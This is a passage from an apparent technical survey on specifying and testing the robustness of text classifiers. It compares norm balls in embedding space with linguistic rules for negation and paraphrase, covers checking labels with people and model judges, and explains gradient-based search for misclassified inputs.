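The first direct evidence that ranking changes in the wrong order by distance causes errors came from images. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen et al., 2019) gives an example in which removing a tennis ball from a photograph is an L2 change of 23.2, while adding noise that people can hardly see is a change of 24.3. A classifier that keeps its prediction the same for every change up to 24.3 must also ignore the removal of the ball, which is the object it is supposed to identify.

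The same five researchers made such images systematically from handwritten digits, both in this paper and in the one led by Tramèr a year later. To alter an 8, for example, their program slightly rotated, shifted or resized images of other digits and picked the one closest to the 8. When the limit was on the number of changed pixels, the program then grouped the differences between the two images into clusters and copied over only the clusters needed to change the digit. Under the L-infinity limit, it moved every pixel towards the other image by up to a fixed amount, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart. The researchers also altered some digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of them agreed on a new digit. The table gives Tramèr and colleagues' figures.

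| Permitted change | Made by | Images that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount (26 on average) | Program | 55% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

Jacobsen and colleagues' table also gives 55 and 21 per cent in its first two rows, but their text says 48 and 14 images out of 100 met the 70 per cent threshold. By either set of figures, balls of sizes that researchers had used to measure robustness contained many images with a different correct label.

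Tramèr and colleagues ran classifiers on the images that people had relabelled. When a few pixels had been changed, an ordinary classifier matched the new labels 80 per cent of the time, and five classifiers designed to be robust matched them 27 to 58 per cent of the time. When every pixel had been changed by up to 0.4, the ordinary classifier matched 51 per cent of the new labels and the robust ones 8 to 27 per cent. Not all of the robust classifiers were designed for the norm being tested, so some of their errors fall outside the robustness they were meant to have. The earlier paper is weaker evidence on this point. Its ordinary classifier scored 54 per cent on the few-pixel images, slightly below two of the robust ones, and got none of the L-infinity images right.

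The most striking case is a classifier with a proof that, for 87 per cent of test images, it gives the original's correct label to every image within an L-infinity distance of 0.4. Across all 100 of the program's images at that distance, it kept the original label for 96 per cent but agreed with people on only 63 per cent. On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The proof is correct, but people no longer see the original digit in many of these images, so keeping the original label, as the proof guarantees, makes the classifier wrong.

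Ordinary accuracy figures did not reveal the problem. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the uniformity of the dataset, in which the digits are centred and nearly all pixels are black or white. No training image falls in the part of a ball where the correct label changes, so a classifier can be too robust and still fit the data. It can also rely on features that don't define a digit but happen to work in this dataset. The number of bright pixels is one such feature, since it helps to identify an 8 and remains useful under changes of 0.4 per pixel.

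These results don't rule out every radius, because a small enough ball contains only images that people label alike. But among classifiers trained with radii from 0 to 0.4, those trained with larger radii agreed with people less often on the altered images, and a classifier trained at 0.2 already did worse than an ordinary one on images altered by 0.3 or more. Jacobsen and colleagues add that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, so one radius may not suit a whole dataset.

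### How often sentences are in the right order

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, measured how often a suitable radius exists for text. The work concerns search systems, which embed a query and return the documents with the most similar embeddings, but a ball around a sentence raises the same problem for a classifier. Given a set of meaning-preserving edits and a set of meaning-changing edits of a text, Koomullil computes two radii from the L2 distances between sentence embeddings:

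- R_inv is the distance from the text to the farthest meaning-preserving edit.
- R_sig is the distance from the text to the nearest meaning-changing edit.

The gap between them is Δ² = R_sig² − R_inv². If Δ² is positive, a radius equal to R_inv covers every meaning-preserving edit and no meaning-changing one. Otherwise, no radius does. An encoder that gave every text the same vector would have a perfect R_inv of zero, but it would fail because its R_sig would also be zero.

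The first experiment used 209 questions of about 10 to 20 tokens from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions whose answers combine facts from several passages. GPT-5 wrote 25 meaning-preserving and 15 meaning-changing edits for each question, and three language models checked them. All three accepted 95 per cent of the edits, and the lowest pairwise kappa was 0.887, so the categories were consistent as judged by language models. Koomullil embedded the questions and edits with two encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and the freely available all-mpnet-base-v2.

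The order was correct for 30 per cent of the questions with the first encoder and 20 per cent with the second. Koomullil had set thresholds of 80 and 60 per cent in advance. The median gap was negative for both encoders.

This is a worst-case comparison, so one distant paraphrase out of 25, or one close reversal out of 15, is enough for a question to fail. Adding more edits can only increase R_inv or reduce R_sig, so the percentages would fall or stay the same. We cannot conclude from them that a typical reversal lies closer than a typical paraphrase. The worst case is still the appropriate test for a ball, because a ball requires the same label for everything inside it.

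Koomullil also compared one type of edit with another. The table gives the share of short questions for which OpenAI's encoder gave the right order. "Surface" edits change only spacing, capitals or punctuation, and a changed attribute is a single altered detail, such as a date or a number.

| Meaning-preserving edit | Meaning-changing edit | Right order |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Different name | 96.7% |
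| Synonym | Different name | 91.3% |
| Surface | Negation | 86.5% |
| Reordering | Different name | 86.1% |
| Paraphrase | Different name | 84.7% |
| Synonym | Negation | 83.6% |
| Reordering | Changed attribute | 45.5% |
| Paraphrase | Changed attribute | 45.0% |

Koomullil did not plan this breakdown in advance and treats the high figures as hypotheses for further experiments. Each row also involves fewer edits than the main comparison, which alone raises the percentages. The contrast between names and attributes is nevertheless large, and the second encoder gave the combinations the same ranking. With every type of meaning-preserving edit included, the order was right for 79 per cent of questions when the meaning-changing edits changed a name, 60 per cent when they were negations and 38 per cent when they changed an attribute. A ball may therefore be a reasonable specification for a system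 that has to ignore punctuation and detect a different name, but it is a poor one if the system has to ignore rewording and detect a different dose.

### Longer texts and larger edits

The second experiment replaced the questions with 64 paragraphs of about 110 tokens. The order was right for all 64 with OpenAI's encoder and for 63, or 98 per cent, with the other encoder. Because there were so few paragraphs, the 95 per cent confidence intervals have lower bounds of 94 and 92 per cent. The median gap rose to 0.39 and 0.42, and every combination of edit types scored at least 98 per cent, including paraphrase against a changed attribute.

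This is surprising, because changing one detail should move the embedding less in a longer text. If a sentence embedding were a plain average of word vectors, replacing one word in 110 would move it a tenth as far as replacing one word in 11. The nearest meaning-changing edit should then be closer to the original in longer texts. Koomullil used the same generator, judges and encoders in both experiments, but how much of each paragraph an edit rewrote could still vary.

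The size of the gap suggests that many of the meaning-changing edits probably rewrote much of the paragraph. Both encoders produce vectors of length 1, so the squared distance between two vectors equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way. A median gap of 0.39 means that, for at least half the paragraphs, even the nearest meaning-changing edit had a squared distance of 0.39 or more, and so a cosine similarity of about 0.8 or less. Changing one date in a paragraph is unlikely to move an embedding that far. The result may therefore reflect the size of the edits as much as the length of the texts, and it does not establish that a ball is safe for a long document in which one detail changes.

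The size of edits also matters for the short questions. Koomullil attributes the failures there to encoders whose embeddings of short texts depend more on wording than on meaning, since a negation changes one or two tokens and a paraphrase may change nearly all of them. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) tests this with two comparisons. When the comparison ignored how much the wording changed, reversing a statement appeared to move the embedding less than restating it in all 180 cases. When wording and meaning were varied separately, reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons, so embeddings do reflect negation, although the first comparison alone would suggest otherwise.

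*Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) uses a similar control, comparing the insertion of "not" with a harmless insertion of the same number of tokens. But even when edits are matched in size, embeddings do not always separate those that change meaning from those that preserve it. *Distance-to-Distance Ratio* (2026) replaces words either with synonyms or with random words, such as "than" for "right" in "right relations". Two common sentence vectors, the average of the token vectors and the vector of the final token, gave largely overlapping similarity scores for the two kinds of replacement.

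Matching explains Koomullil's result for short questions, but it does not make the ball a workable specification of robustness. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* argues that the imbalance comes from language itself, because people negate a sentence by adding to it and restate it by replacing its words. A radius has to work for the edits people actually make, and those that reverse a verdict tend to be smaller than those that preserve it.

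Even when an encoder has a radius that separates the edits, a classifier may not give the same label everywhere within it. Koomullil proves that, for vectors of length 1, a paraphrase at distance r changes the similarity between a query and any document by at most r. A decision with a margin larger than R_inv therefore survives every paraphrase in the set. In practice, the margins were too small for this guarantee to help. A paraphrase changed the ten documents returned in 81 to 85 per cent of cases for short questions and 63 to 73 per cent for paragraphs. The radius was also a very poor predictor of which paraphrases would change the results, with F1 scores of 0.13 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

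### The embedding gap

Casadio and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between a region of embedding space and the sentences it should represent. Part of the gap comes from sentences in the region that have the wrong label. The rest comes from vectors that correspond to no text, which make up almost all of any ball because there are infinitely many vectors but only finitely many texts of a given length.

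Liu and colleagues shifted the input embeddings of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, an open-weight language model, in the direction that most increased its error, up to an L2 distance of 0.1 for the whole text. They then mapped each shifted vector back to the token with the most similar embedding. No token changed across six tasks, which included detecting anger, classifying news and summarising. Even in the closest case, the shifted vector's cosine similarity to the original token's embedding was 0.07 higher than to any other token's.

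Perturbations of this kind can still lower a model's score considerably. When Liu and colleagues trained the model on the six tasks in turn, its average score was 55.2 on ordinary inputs and 37.5 across five kinds of attack, four of which alter only the embeddings. This shows the gap between continuous and discrete robustness in a real model, where an attack can change the output even though every shifted vector still decodes to the original token. The measurement covers only one model and one radius, and decoding to the nearest token checks only the vectors the attack produced, not the other points in the ball.

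A small ball may contain no text except the original, in which case robustness over it does not show that the classifier handles typos, synonyms or paraphrases. Enlarging the ball brings in other texts, but some of them may need a different label. Koomullil's figures for surface edits and changed names suggest there may be a useful range of sizes in between, but finding it requires embedding real edits. A failure inside the ball also needs checking, because no user can trigger it by typing if it occurs at a vector that no text produces.

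### Where a ball is the right specification

A ball is a sensible specification when the embedding can change while the text stays the same. A company may store embeddings at lower precision to save space, or run the same model on different hardware, and both can shift the numbers slightly. If the text is still "the movie was good", the label should stay the same for every shift of that size. The possible rounding error determines the radius. Koomullil's method allows for this kind of error by adding it to the measured radius before comparing the radius with a margin.

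Some attackers can also supply embedding vectors directly. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can do this, as can customers of a service that accepts embeddings. Discrete robustness is too weak in these cases because the inputs can include vectors that match no word. But the radius is harder to justify, because an attacker who can move a vector by 0.1 can usually move it by 10. A ball is a complete specification only if something limits the change, such as a check that rejects vectors too far from any known token. Without such a limit, robustness over the ball only forces the attacker to make a larger change.

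Continuous signals such as audio are closer to images. Adding a little noise to a recording of someone saying "the movie was good" produces another possible recording, and listeners will hear the same words. We can choose a radius based on the level of background noise or the limits of hearing. A large enough change can still turn one word into another, so the limit that Tramèr and colleagues found for digits applies here too.

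A ball can also be used in training as a regulariser rather than as a specification. A regulariser discourages a model from fitting its training examples too closely. For a quarter of each batch of examples, Liu and colleagues find a harmful shift of the embeddings within a small radius and train the model to give the correct answer there as well. The only assumption is that smoother models tend to be better. The added training raised the average score from 55.2 to 55.9 on ordinary inputs and from 37.5 to 43.2 under attack. Random shifts of the same size did not help on ordinary inputs, where the score was 55.1. The radius has to be tuned by experiment because a smaller one is not always better. The score on ordinary inputs was 53.9 at a radius of 0.15 and 56.7 at 0.30.

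## Specifying robustness as a linguistic rule

A norm ball suits cases where a text's numerical representation changes but its words stay the same. When people change the words, we can specify the change with a linguistic rule. The rule doesn't depend on distance, so one specification can include both "an enjoyable thriller" and "the movie was bad", each with its own label. However, someone has to write the rule and check its labels.

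### The definitions

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska start from the oracle, the ideal judge of labels, who also rejects texts that do not belong to the task. A linguistic rule R takes a text s and returns a set of texts R(s) that show one linguistic phenomenon, such as negation, and whose labels the oracle can supply. A classifier is locally semantically robust at s if

average performance on the texts in R(s) ≥ p − τ,

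where p is its performance on ordinary texts and τ (tau) is the largest drop we are willing to accept. They call the resulting property bounded invariance, since performance may fall under the rule, but only by τ. The global version applies the same bound across the texts of the task, not just to the rewritings of a single one.

The scale of p runs from 0 for a classifier that guesses to 1 for a perfect one. The tables in the same paper give plain accuracy instead, so guessing between two equally common labels scores 50 per cent. For two such labels, the natural conversion from accuracy to the scale of p is 2 × accuracy − 1.

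Suppose a classifier labels 90 per cent of ordinary reviews correctly, so that p is 0.8, and we set τ at 0.1. On the rewritten texts it needs a performance of at least 0.7, which corresponds to an accuracy of 85 per cent. If a negation rule turns "the movie was good" into 20 texts, the classifier passes with 18 correct labels (accuracy 90 per cent, performance 0.8) but fails with 16 (accuracy 80 per cent, performance 0.6). Using accuracy instead of performance in the formula would give a threshold of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and 16 out of 20 would wrongly count as a pass.

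All 20 texts in this example are negative, so a classifier that always answers "negative" would get them all right. The global version prevents this by also including negated versions of negative reviews, but a constant classifier can still satisfy it. A classifier that always answers "positive" is right on half of a balanced set of reviews, so its p is 0. Negating every review swaps the labels, but the classifier is still right on half of them, so it is semantically robust even with τ at zero. It is also norm-ball robust everywhere, so either kind of robustness means little unless p is reported with it.

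In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 language models yes-or-no questions about what follows from statements containing "probably", "might" or "must". They scored each model by the lower of two accuracies, one for questions whose correct answer is yes and one for those whose answer is no, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero. Only 9 of the 29 models did better than chance.

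### What changes when a rule replaces a ball

Moving from a ball to a rule changes the set of inputs from vectors to texts. It also changes the requirement, because norm-ball robustness covers every point in the ball, while semantic robustness concerns an average. These two choices are independent, as the other two combinations in this table show.

| | On average | For every member |
|---|---|---|
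| Vectors in a ball | Most random small shifts leave the label unchanged | Norm-ball robustness |
| Texts from a rule | Semantic robustness | Robustness to all combinations of listed synonyms, as Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues define it |

The classifier that got 18 of 20 negated texts right is semantically robust, but it would fail a requirement to get every text right. If a classifier is proved robust within a ball but does badly on a linguistic rule, the cause is the new texts, since an average is the more lenient requirement. If a classifier does well on a rule but badly on a ball, the cause could be either the different texts or the stricter requirement.

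The appropriate requirement depends on who makes the edits. Someone trying to get past a filter can try all 20 versions and keep one of the two that work, so an average accuracy of 90 per cent offers little protection against them. An ordinary user who writes a negated sentence would meet an error one time in ten if users chose among the 20 forms as evenly as the rule does, but they probably don't. People write "not good" far more often than "it is false that it was good", so an average over a rule's output describes real use only if the rule weights each form by how often people use it.

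Norm-ball robustness requires the classifier's output to match its own output on the original, f(x′) = f(x), whatever the correct label is, while semantic robustness requires each output to match the oracle's label. A linguistic rule can therefore reverse the label, as negation does, and a classifier that labeled the original correctly then fails if it keeps its answer. A classifier that wrongly labels "the movie was good" negative is norm-ball robust if it gives that label everywhere in the ball. If it also labels every paraphrase negative, it fails under a paraphrase rule, because all of those labels are wrong.

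La Malfa and Kwiatkowska claim that linguistic rules can reproduce word substitution but not a continuous ball. For substitution, we write a rule that replaces each word with any other word whose vector lies within epsilon. The rule produces exactly the set of texts that discrete robustness covers. We set p to 1 and τ to 0 to require the classifier to be right on every text, since an average over finitely many texts is perfect only if each one is right. No rule can reproduce the continuous ball, because rules produce texts and almost no vector in the ball corresponds to a text.

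The rule is equivalent to discrete robustness only when every substitution preserves the label. If "bad" lies within epsilon of "good", both specifications include "the movie was bad" as a variant of "the movie was good". Discrete robustness requires the classifier to keep the original label, "positive", but the rule requires "negative" because it takes the label from the oracle.

### Writing a rule for negation

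The simplest rule is a template with slots. For example, "the [thing] was [adjective]" can be filled with three things (movie, film, plot), four adjectives of praise (good, funny, original, convincing) and four of criticism (bad, dull, clumsy, boring). This gives 24 plain sentences, each with a label determined by its adjective. The next step is to negate them, and English has several ways to do this.

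| Form | Example | Label | A case that breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | The movie was not good | Negative | "The movie was not only good but moving" |
| "it is false that" | It is false that the movie was good | Negative | "It is false that the movie was good and short" |
| "failed to" | The movie failed to impress | Negative | "The movie never failed to impress" |
| "un-" | The movie was unfunny | Negative | "The movie was unbelievable" |
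| Two negations | It is false that the movie was not good | Positive | "The movie was not bad", if there are more than two labels |

Most of the failures come from scope, the part of the sentence that a negation applies to. In "the movie was not good", the scope of "not" is "good". In "not only good but moving", the scope is "only", so the phrase is still positive. "It is false that" applies to everything after it, so "it is false that the movie was good and short" is true of a good but long movie. Some sentences are ambiguous. "Every joke was not funny" can mean that no joke was funny or that some were not, and "I didn't like it because of the cast" may come from someone who liked the movie for other reasons. A rule should place the negation where only one reading is possible, which is easy in a short template but hard in a real review.

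"Failed to" needs a verb, so it requires its own list of words. It also implies that someone expected the film to succeed, which makes it slightly harsher than "did not". The prefix "un-" attaches only to some adjectives. It works with three of the four words of praise, but "ungood" is not a word, and an oracle might reject a sentence containing it. The prefix also doesn't reliably reverse a verdict, since people use "unbelievable" for films they loved. The safest method is a hand-checked list of pairs such as "funny" and "unfunny".

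Adding "not" to a question may not reverse its meaning. Hasan and colleagues point out that "Is it not probable that ...?" can sound as if the speaker expects a yes, and "Isn't this movie good?" is likewise closer to praise than to doubt. They therefore built most of their negated questions from opposites, changing "Is it true that" to "Is it false that", and added some with "not" for comparison. On questions with the same meaning, model accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points depending on the form of negation. A model that passes a negation rule using only "not" may therefore fail on other forms, so the results for each form are worth reporting separately.

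The label for nested negations can be found by multiplication. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) assigns +1 to an affirmative statement and −1 to a negated one, then multiplies the values of a pair of statements. If the premise is that John did not visit a place and the claim is that he did, the product is −1 and the claim is false. If both are negated, the product is +1 and the claim is true. This works only when both statements describe the same event. If the claim concerns a different place, the answer is "unknown" whatever the product. By the same arithmetic, each "not" or "it is false that" within a single sentence reverses the label, and two cancel out. Doan and colleagues leave out words such as "every", whose interaction with negation cannot be represented by a sign alone.

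Multiplication also fails for "not bad", because "bad" is not the negation of "good". A film can be neither, so "not bad" covers everything from mediocre to superb. One of La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's negation templates labels "not bad" as positive, which suits a task with only two labels. With finer labels, the rule could require only that "not bad" score higher than "bad". "It is false that the movie was not good" does not have this problem, because both negations apply to "good" and logically cancel.

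### Four ways to produce the edits

Templates are one of four common ways to produce edited texts. Another is a programmable string transformation, which consists of a pattern to find, a rule for rewriting it and a limit on how often to apply the rule. For example, a specification might allow deleting at most one of "the" and "was", and replacing at most one of "movie" and "good" with either of two synonyms. Counting no change as an option, there are three options for the deletion and five for the replacement, so "the movie was good" has 15 versions. A third way is for an expert to write a contrast set, a small group of texts made by hand by changing a real test example as little as possible, usually so that the correct label changes. The fourth is to ask a language model to rewrite the text.

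| Method | Coverage | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Short, uniform sentences | Low, mostly for the word lists | One bad template gives every text it produces a wrong label |
| String transformation | Any existing text, but only local edits | Low | A pattern matches in a context that its author did not foresee |
| Contrast set | Natural texts and subtle changes of label | High, since an expert writes each text | Occasional slips and few examples |
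| Language model | Almost any rewriting, in many languages | Low per text, plus checking | Scattered changes of meaning that are hard to predict |

String transformations are most reliable when they are meant to leave the label unchanged. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models, notes that it is hard to specify a general procedure that changes the meaning of a text and gives the new correct answer. A program that inserts "not" after "was" works on "the movie was good". But it turns "it was the cast that made the movie good" into "it was not the cast that made the movie good", which is still positive. The main reason to have people write contrast sets is that they avoid this mistake.

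Edits that look harmless can cause errors in predictable places. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos to existing test questions and deleted, split and merged words. They kept the typos out of equations, but still found errors from edits such as splitting "greater than", or deleting "of" or "to" from a statement about quantities.

Language models make label-changing edits much easier to produce. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of tests for models that grade answers, uses a language model to rewrite responses so that the correct grade is reversed but the topic and structure stay the same. The language model also writes paraphrases that should keep their grade. *PTEB* (2025) uses model-written paraphrases to test embeddings on 20 datasets in 25 languages, and generates new ones for each evaluation so that nobody can tune a model to a fixed set. *The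 Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) argues that tests should cover several kinds of edit, not only paraphrase, and report them separately, because a single robustness score can hide differences between models.

Language models occasionally make errors when paraphrasing. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), GPT-5.1 compared 100 paraphrased passages of reasoning from each of three fields with the originals, and judged 98 per cent equivalent in science, 93 per cent in mathematics and 92 per cent in logic. Those passages are much longer than a review sentence, so the error rate for short texts may well be lower.

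Models may also write paraphrases that are too easy. Romanou and colleagues found that GPT-4o's paraphrases lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by only 0.38 percentage points, while the worst type of word-level edit lowered it by 6.49 points. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, however, lost 5.66 points on paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a model's rewriting may make a question easier by standardising its language. Faghih and colleagues try to avoid trivial rewrites by asking for changes of structure or tone and keeping only paraphrases whose word overlap with the original is below 0.8.

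### Checking that the labels are right

A small share of wrong labels can badly distort a test. Suppose a rule produces 1,000 texts, 20 of which have the wrong label, and a classifier gives the correct answer for 97 per cent of the texts, whether or not their labels are right. It makes about 29 mistakes on the 980 correctly labelled texts. It also answers about 19 of the other 20 correctly, but the test counts these answers as mistakes. The measured error is therefore 4.9 per cent instead of 3, and about 40 per cent of the reported failures are correct answers. A program that searches for failures makes this worse, because it keeps the edits that change the classifier's answer, including edits that should change it.

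Attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms are the best-studied case. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two of them, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, whose inventors had said the edits preserved meaning. In a review that praised "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride", TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "romantic ride" to "sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction switched from "positive" to "negative", which counted as a success for the attack. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, and proposed an average of 4 as the threshold for meaning-preserving edits. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70.

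*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, had reported a much better result from its own human evaluation. Judges rated each edited text as similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to the original, and the average score for film reviews was 0.91 out of 1. Morris and colleagues argue that people may call two sentences "similar" just because few words differ. Later studies of the same attack used still other questions.

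| Study of TextFooler | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Is BERT Really Robust?* | Whether the texts are similar | 0.91 out of 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Whether the changes preserve the meaning | 3.28 out of 5 |
| Herel and colleagues | Whether the texts have similar meanings | About 43% of film-review edits accepted |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Whether the edited text is positive or negative | 85.9% match the original label |

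Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, had five annotators rate pairs of texts and recalculated the attack success rate, counting only edits whose average rating reached the middle of the scale. The rate fell from 96.4 to 41.5 per cent on film reviews and from 90.5 to 7.2 per cent on longer Yelp reviews. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, found that 96 to 99 per cent of the edits made by four word-substitution attacks did not preserve meaning. They combined human ratings of single substitutions with a probabilistic analysis, and a text with many substitutions presumably has many chances to be counted as changing the meaning.

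The figures from Dyrmishi and colleagues look far more favourable because they concern the label. Participants gave TextFooler's edited texts the official label 85.9 per cent of the time, not significantly less than the 88.78 per cent for unaltered texts. But the edits averaged only 2.47 on a scale from 1 to 4 for preserving meaning. TextFooler's edits are therefore more usable for testing a sentiment classifier than the studies of meaning suggest, though perhaps not for a task that depends on details, such as entailment.

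In *Double Perturbation* (2021), annotators assigned sentiment labels to texts before and after a synonym substitution. The label stayed the same for 85 per cent of ordinary examples but only 71 per cent of those that a program had constructed to make the substitution change a classifier's answer. Anyone checking whether a rule preserves labels should therefore sample from the cases where the classifier fails as well as from everything the rule produces.

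Stricter filters can remove bad edits automatically, but they remove good ones too. Morris and colleagues added a grammar checker to TextFooler, raised the required similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, and required a similarity of 0.98 between whole sentences. People's ratings rose to about 4, and the attack's success rate against BERT on five datasets fell from 85–95 per cent to 5–15 per cent. Morris and colleagues concluded that models are fairly robust to synonym substitution that preserves meaning, and Hauser and colleagues agree.

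The results of Herel and colleagues count against that conclusion. They gave TextFooler a different measure of sentence similarity, trained on labelled data, and it succeeded on 61.4 per cent of film reviews even after annotators had rejected the bad edits. The strict version of the attack, with its usual similarity measure, succeeded on 0.3 per cent. There are therefore many harmful edits that people accept, and the strict filter was discarding nearly all of them. TextFooler's usual measure, the Universal Sentence Encoder, is a poor filter. It gave "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.90, slightly more than the 0.89 it gave "so good" and "so tasty".

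In a good human check, people label a mix of edited and original texts without being told which is which. The originals provide a baseline, since people will not match every official label even on unedited text. If a rule must also preserve meaning, precise instructions help. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) gave native speakers a list of changes that count as errors, including a flipped negation, a changed number and a swapped subject and object, and asked separately whether the paraphrase sounded natural. The validators corrected bad paraphrases and kept them in the dataset, marked as corrected. This avoids the bias caused by discarding them, which tends to remove the sentences that are hardest to paraphrase.

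### Panels of model judges

Human checking is slow, so language models now do much of it. The simplest arrangement, described in MIT LIDS's *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, uses a second model to confirm that the edited sentence means the same as the original. Other arrangements, such as Koomullil's, use several models. *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026) takes its two judges from different companies to reduce the influence of any one model's bias. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Claude 3 Opus wrote four versions of each instruction, people reviewed them, and three other models rated their similarity at 79 to 84 per cent on average.

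A high similarity rating does not show that two texts have the same label. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* also reports an average embedding similarity of 0.93 and compares it with a common threshold of 0.80. "So good" and "so bad" would pass that threshold with the encoder that Herel and colleagues tested. It is better to have each judge label the edited text without seeing the original, and then compare those labels with the one the rule assigns.

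Brittlebench has one of the more thorough checks. Romanou and colleagues count an edit as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to reach it. GPT-5 examined 2,400 edited questions and found five failures, or 0.2 per cent. Three experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 in 94 per cent of cases. If GPT-5 flagged almost nothing in that sample too, nearly all of the remaining 6 per cent must be edits where the experts saw a problem and GPT-5 did not, so the true failure rate could be nearer 6 per cent than 0.2. GPT-4o both wrote and judged the paraphrases, which is best avoided because a model may miss its own mistakes.

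Using several judges helps only if their errors differ, and models trained on similar data may make the same errors. *RoPoLL*, a method for panels of model judges, combines scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. It avoids the mean because a single faulty judge can shift the mean arbitrarily far if scores are unbounded. For a single rating, the geometric median is the ordinary median. If three judges give an edit 5, 5 and 1, the mean is about 3.7 and the median is 5. However, the judge that gave the 1 may be the only one that detected a flipped negation, so disagreements are worth sending to a person.

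Whether a model can replace a human annotator also depends on the task. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) tests whether adding a model to a group of annotators leaves their level of agreement statistically equivalent. The model passed on film ratings from MovieLens (p = 0.004) but not on political claims from PolitiFact (p = 0.155). A panel that works for film reviews therefore needs to be compared with people again before anyone relies on it for a safety filter.

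### Does the oracle exist?

A definition that relies on an oracle may seem impossible to apply to text, because nobody has an oracle for it. In artificial tasks, an oracle can be a formula. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) discusses points on two spheres of different sizes, where the label depends only on a point's distance from the centre, so anyone can calculate whether a change should alter the label. Language has no such formula. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators agreed on only 70 to 80 per cent of sentiment and emotion labels, even though both were correcting labels that a model had already proposed.

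However, the definition needs correct labels only for the texts that one rule produces, not an oracle for all of language. Whoever writes the rule can choose texts with clear labels, such as "the movie was not good", which is clearly negative. Where this is impossible, as with much sarcasm, the objection holds, and nobody can write a rule with a single correct label for each text.

Norm-ball robustness also depends on an assumption about labels, since it is desirable only if an ideal judge would give every point in the ball the same label. Ordinary test accuracy depends on correct labels too. A linguistic rule makes the assumption explicit for each text, so people can check it.

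The definition also tolerates some error in a substitute for the oracle, because it compares two performances. If annotators mislabel ordinary and rewritten texts equally often, both performances fall by similar amounts. Only the additional errors on rewritten texts matter, and τ can allow for them. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, people's performance on the scale from 0 to 1 falls from about 0.78 on ordinary texts to 0.72 on TextFooler's, so a classifier that did exactly as well as people would need a τ of at least 0.06 to pass. For the BAE attack, on which people did little better than chance, the drop is 0.67. A τ that large would let almost any classifier pass, so BAE's edits cannot serve as a linguistic rule for sentiment until someone relabels the edited texts.

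## Testing a classifier on paraphrase, negation and small perturbations

Given a set of inputs and the label each one requires, we can test a classifier by searching for an input that it gets wrong. Any such input proves that the classifier violates the specification, and anyone can confirm this by running the classifier on it again. A search that finds no errors is weaker evidence, because it may have missed some. The right kind of search depends on the specification. A linguistic rule often produces few enough texts to test them all, but synonym lists usually allow too many, and a ball contains infinitely many vectors.

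### Searching a ball

The standard search over a ball is projected gradient descent. It uses the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input changes the score fastest, so the tester needs access to the classifier's internal calculations. The search starts at the embedding of the original text and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the correct label's score at the current vector.
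2. Move a small, fixed distance in the direction that lowers this score fastest.
3. If the new vector is outside the ball, replace it with the nearest vector inside. This is the projection.
4. Stop if the label has changed or the search has reached its limit of steps.

In the invented example with two numbers per word, "good" was at (1.0, 0.2) and the classifier labelled a vector positive whenever its second number was above zero. Suppose the ball around "good" has an L2 radius of 0.25 and each step is 0.15 long. Lowering the second number lowers the score fastest, so the first step leads to (1.0, 0.05), which is still positive. The second step leads to (1.0, −0.10), which is outside the ball because it is 0.30 from "good". The projection moves it back to (1.0, −0.05), on the edge of the ball. The classifier labels this vector negative, so the classifier is not robust around "good" at a radius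 of 0.25.

Under L-infinity, each step moves every number up or down by the same amount, and the projection limits each number's total change to epsilon. Goodfellow and colleagues' attack on images was a single step of this kind, of size epsilon. Several short steps usually work better because the gradient of a neural network changes from point to point. The search can still get stuck where every short step raises the score, so testers repeat it from several random starting points. If a classifier's score is flat around most inputs, the search has no direction to follow, and the classifier may pass the test without being robust.

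### Replacing words greedily

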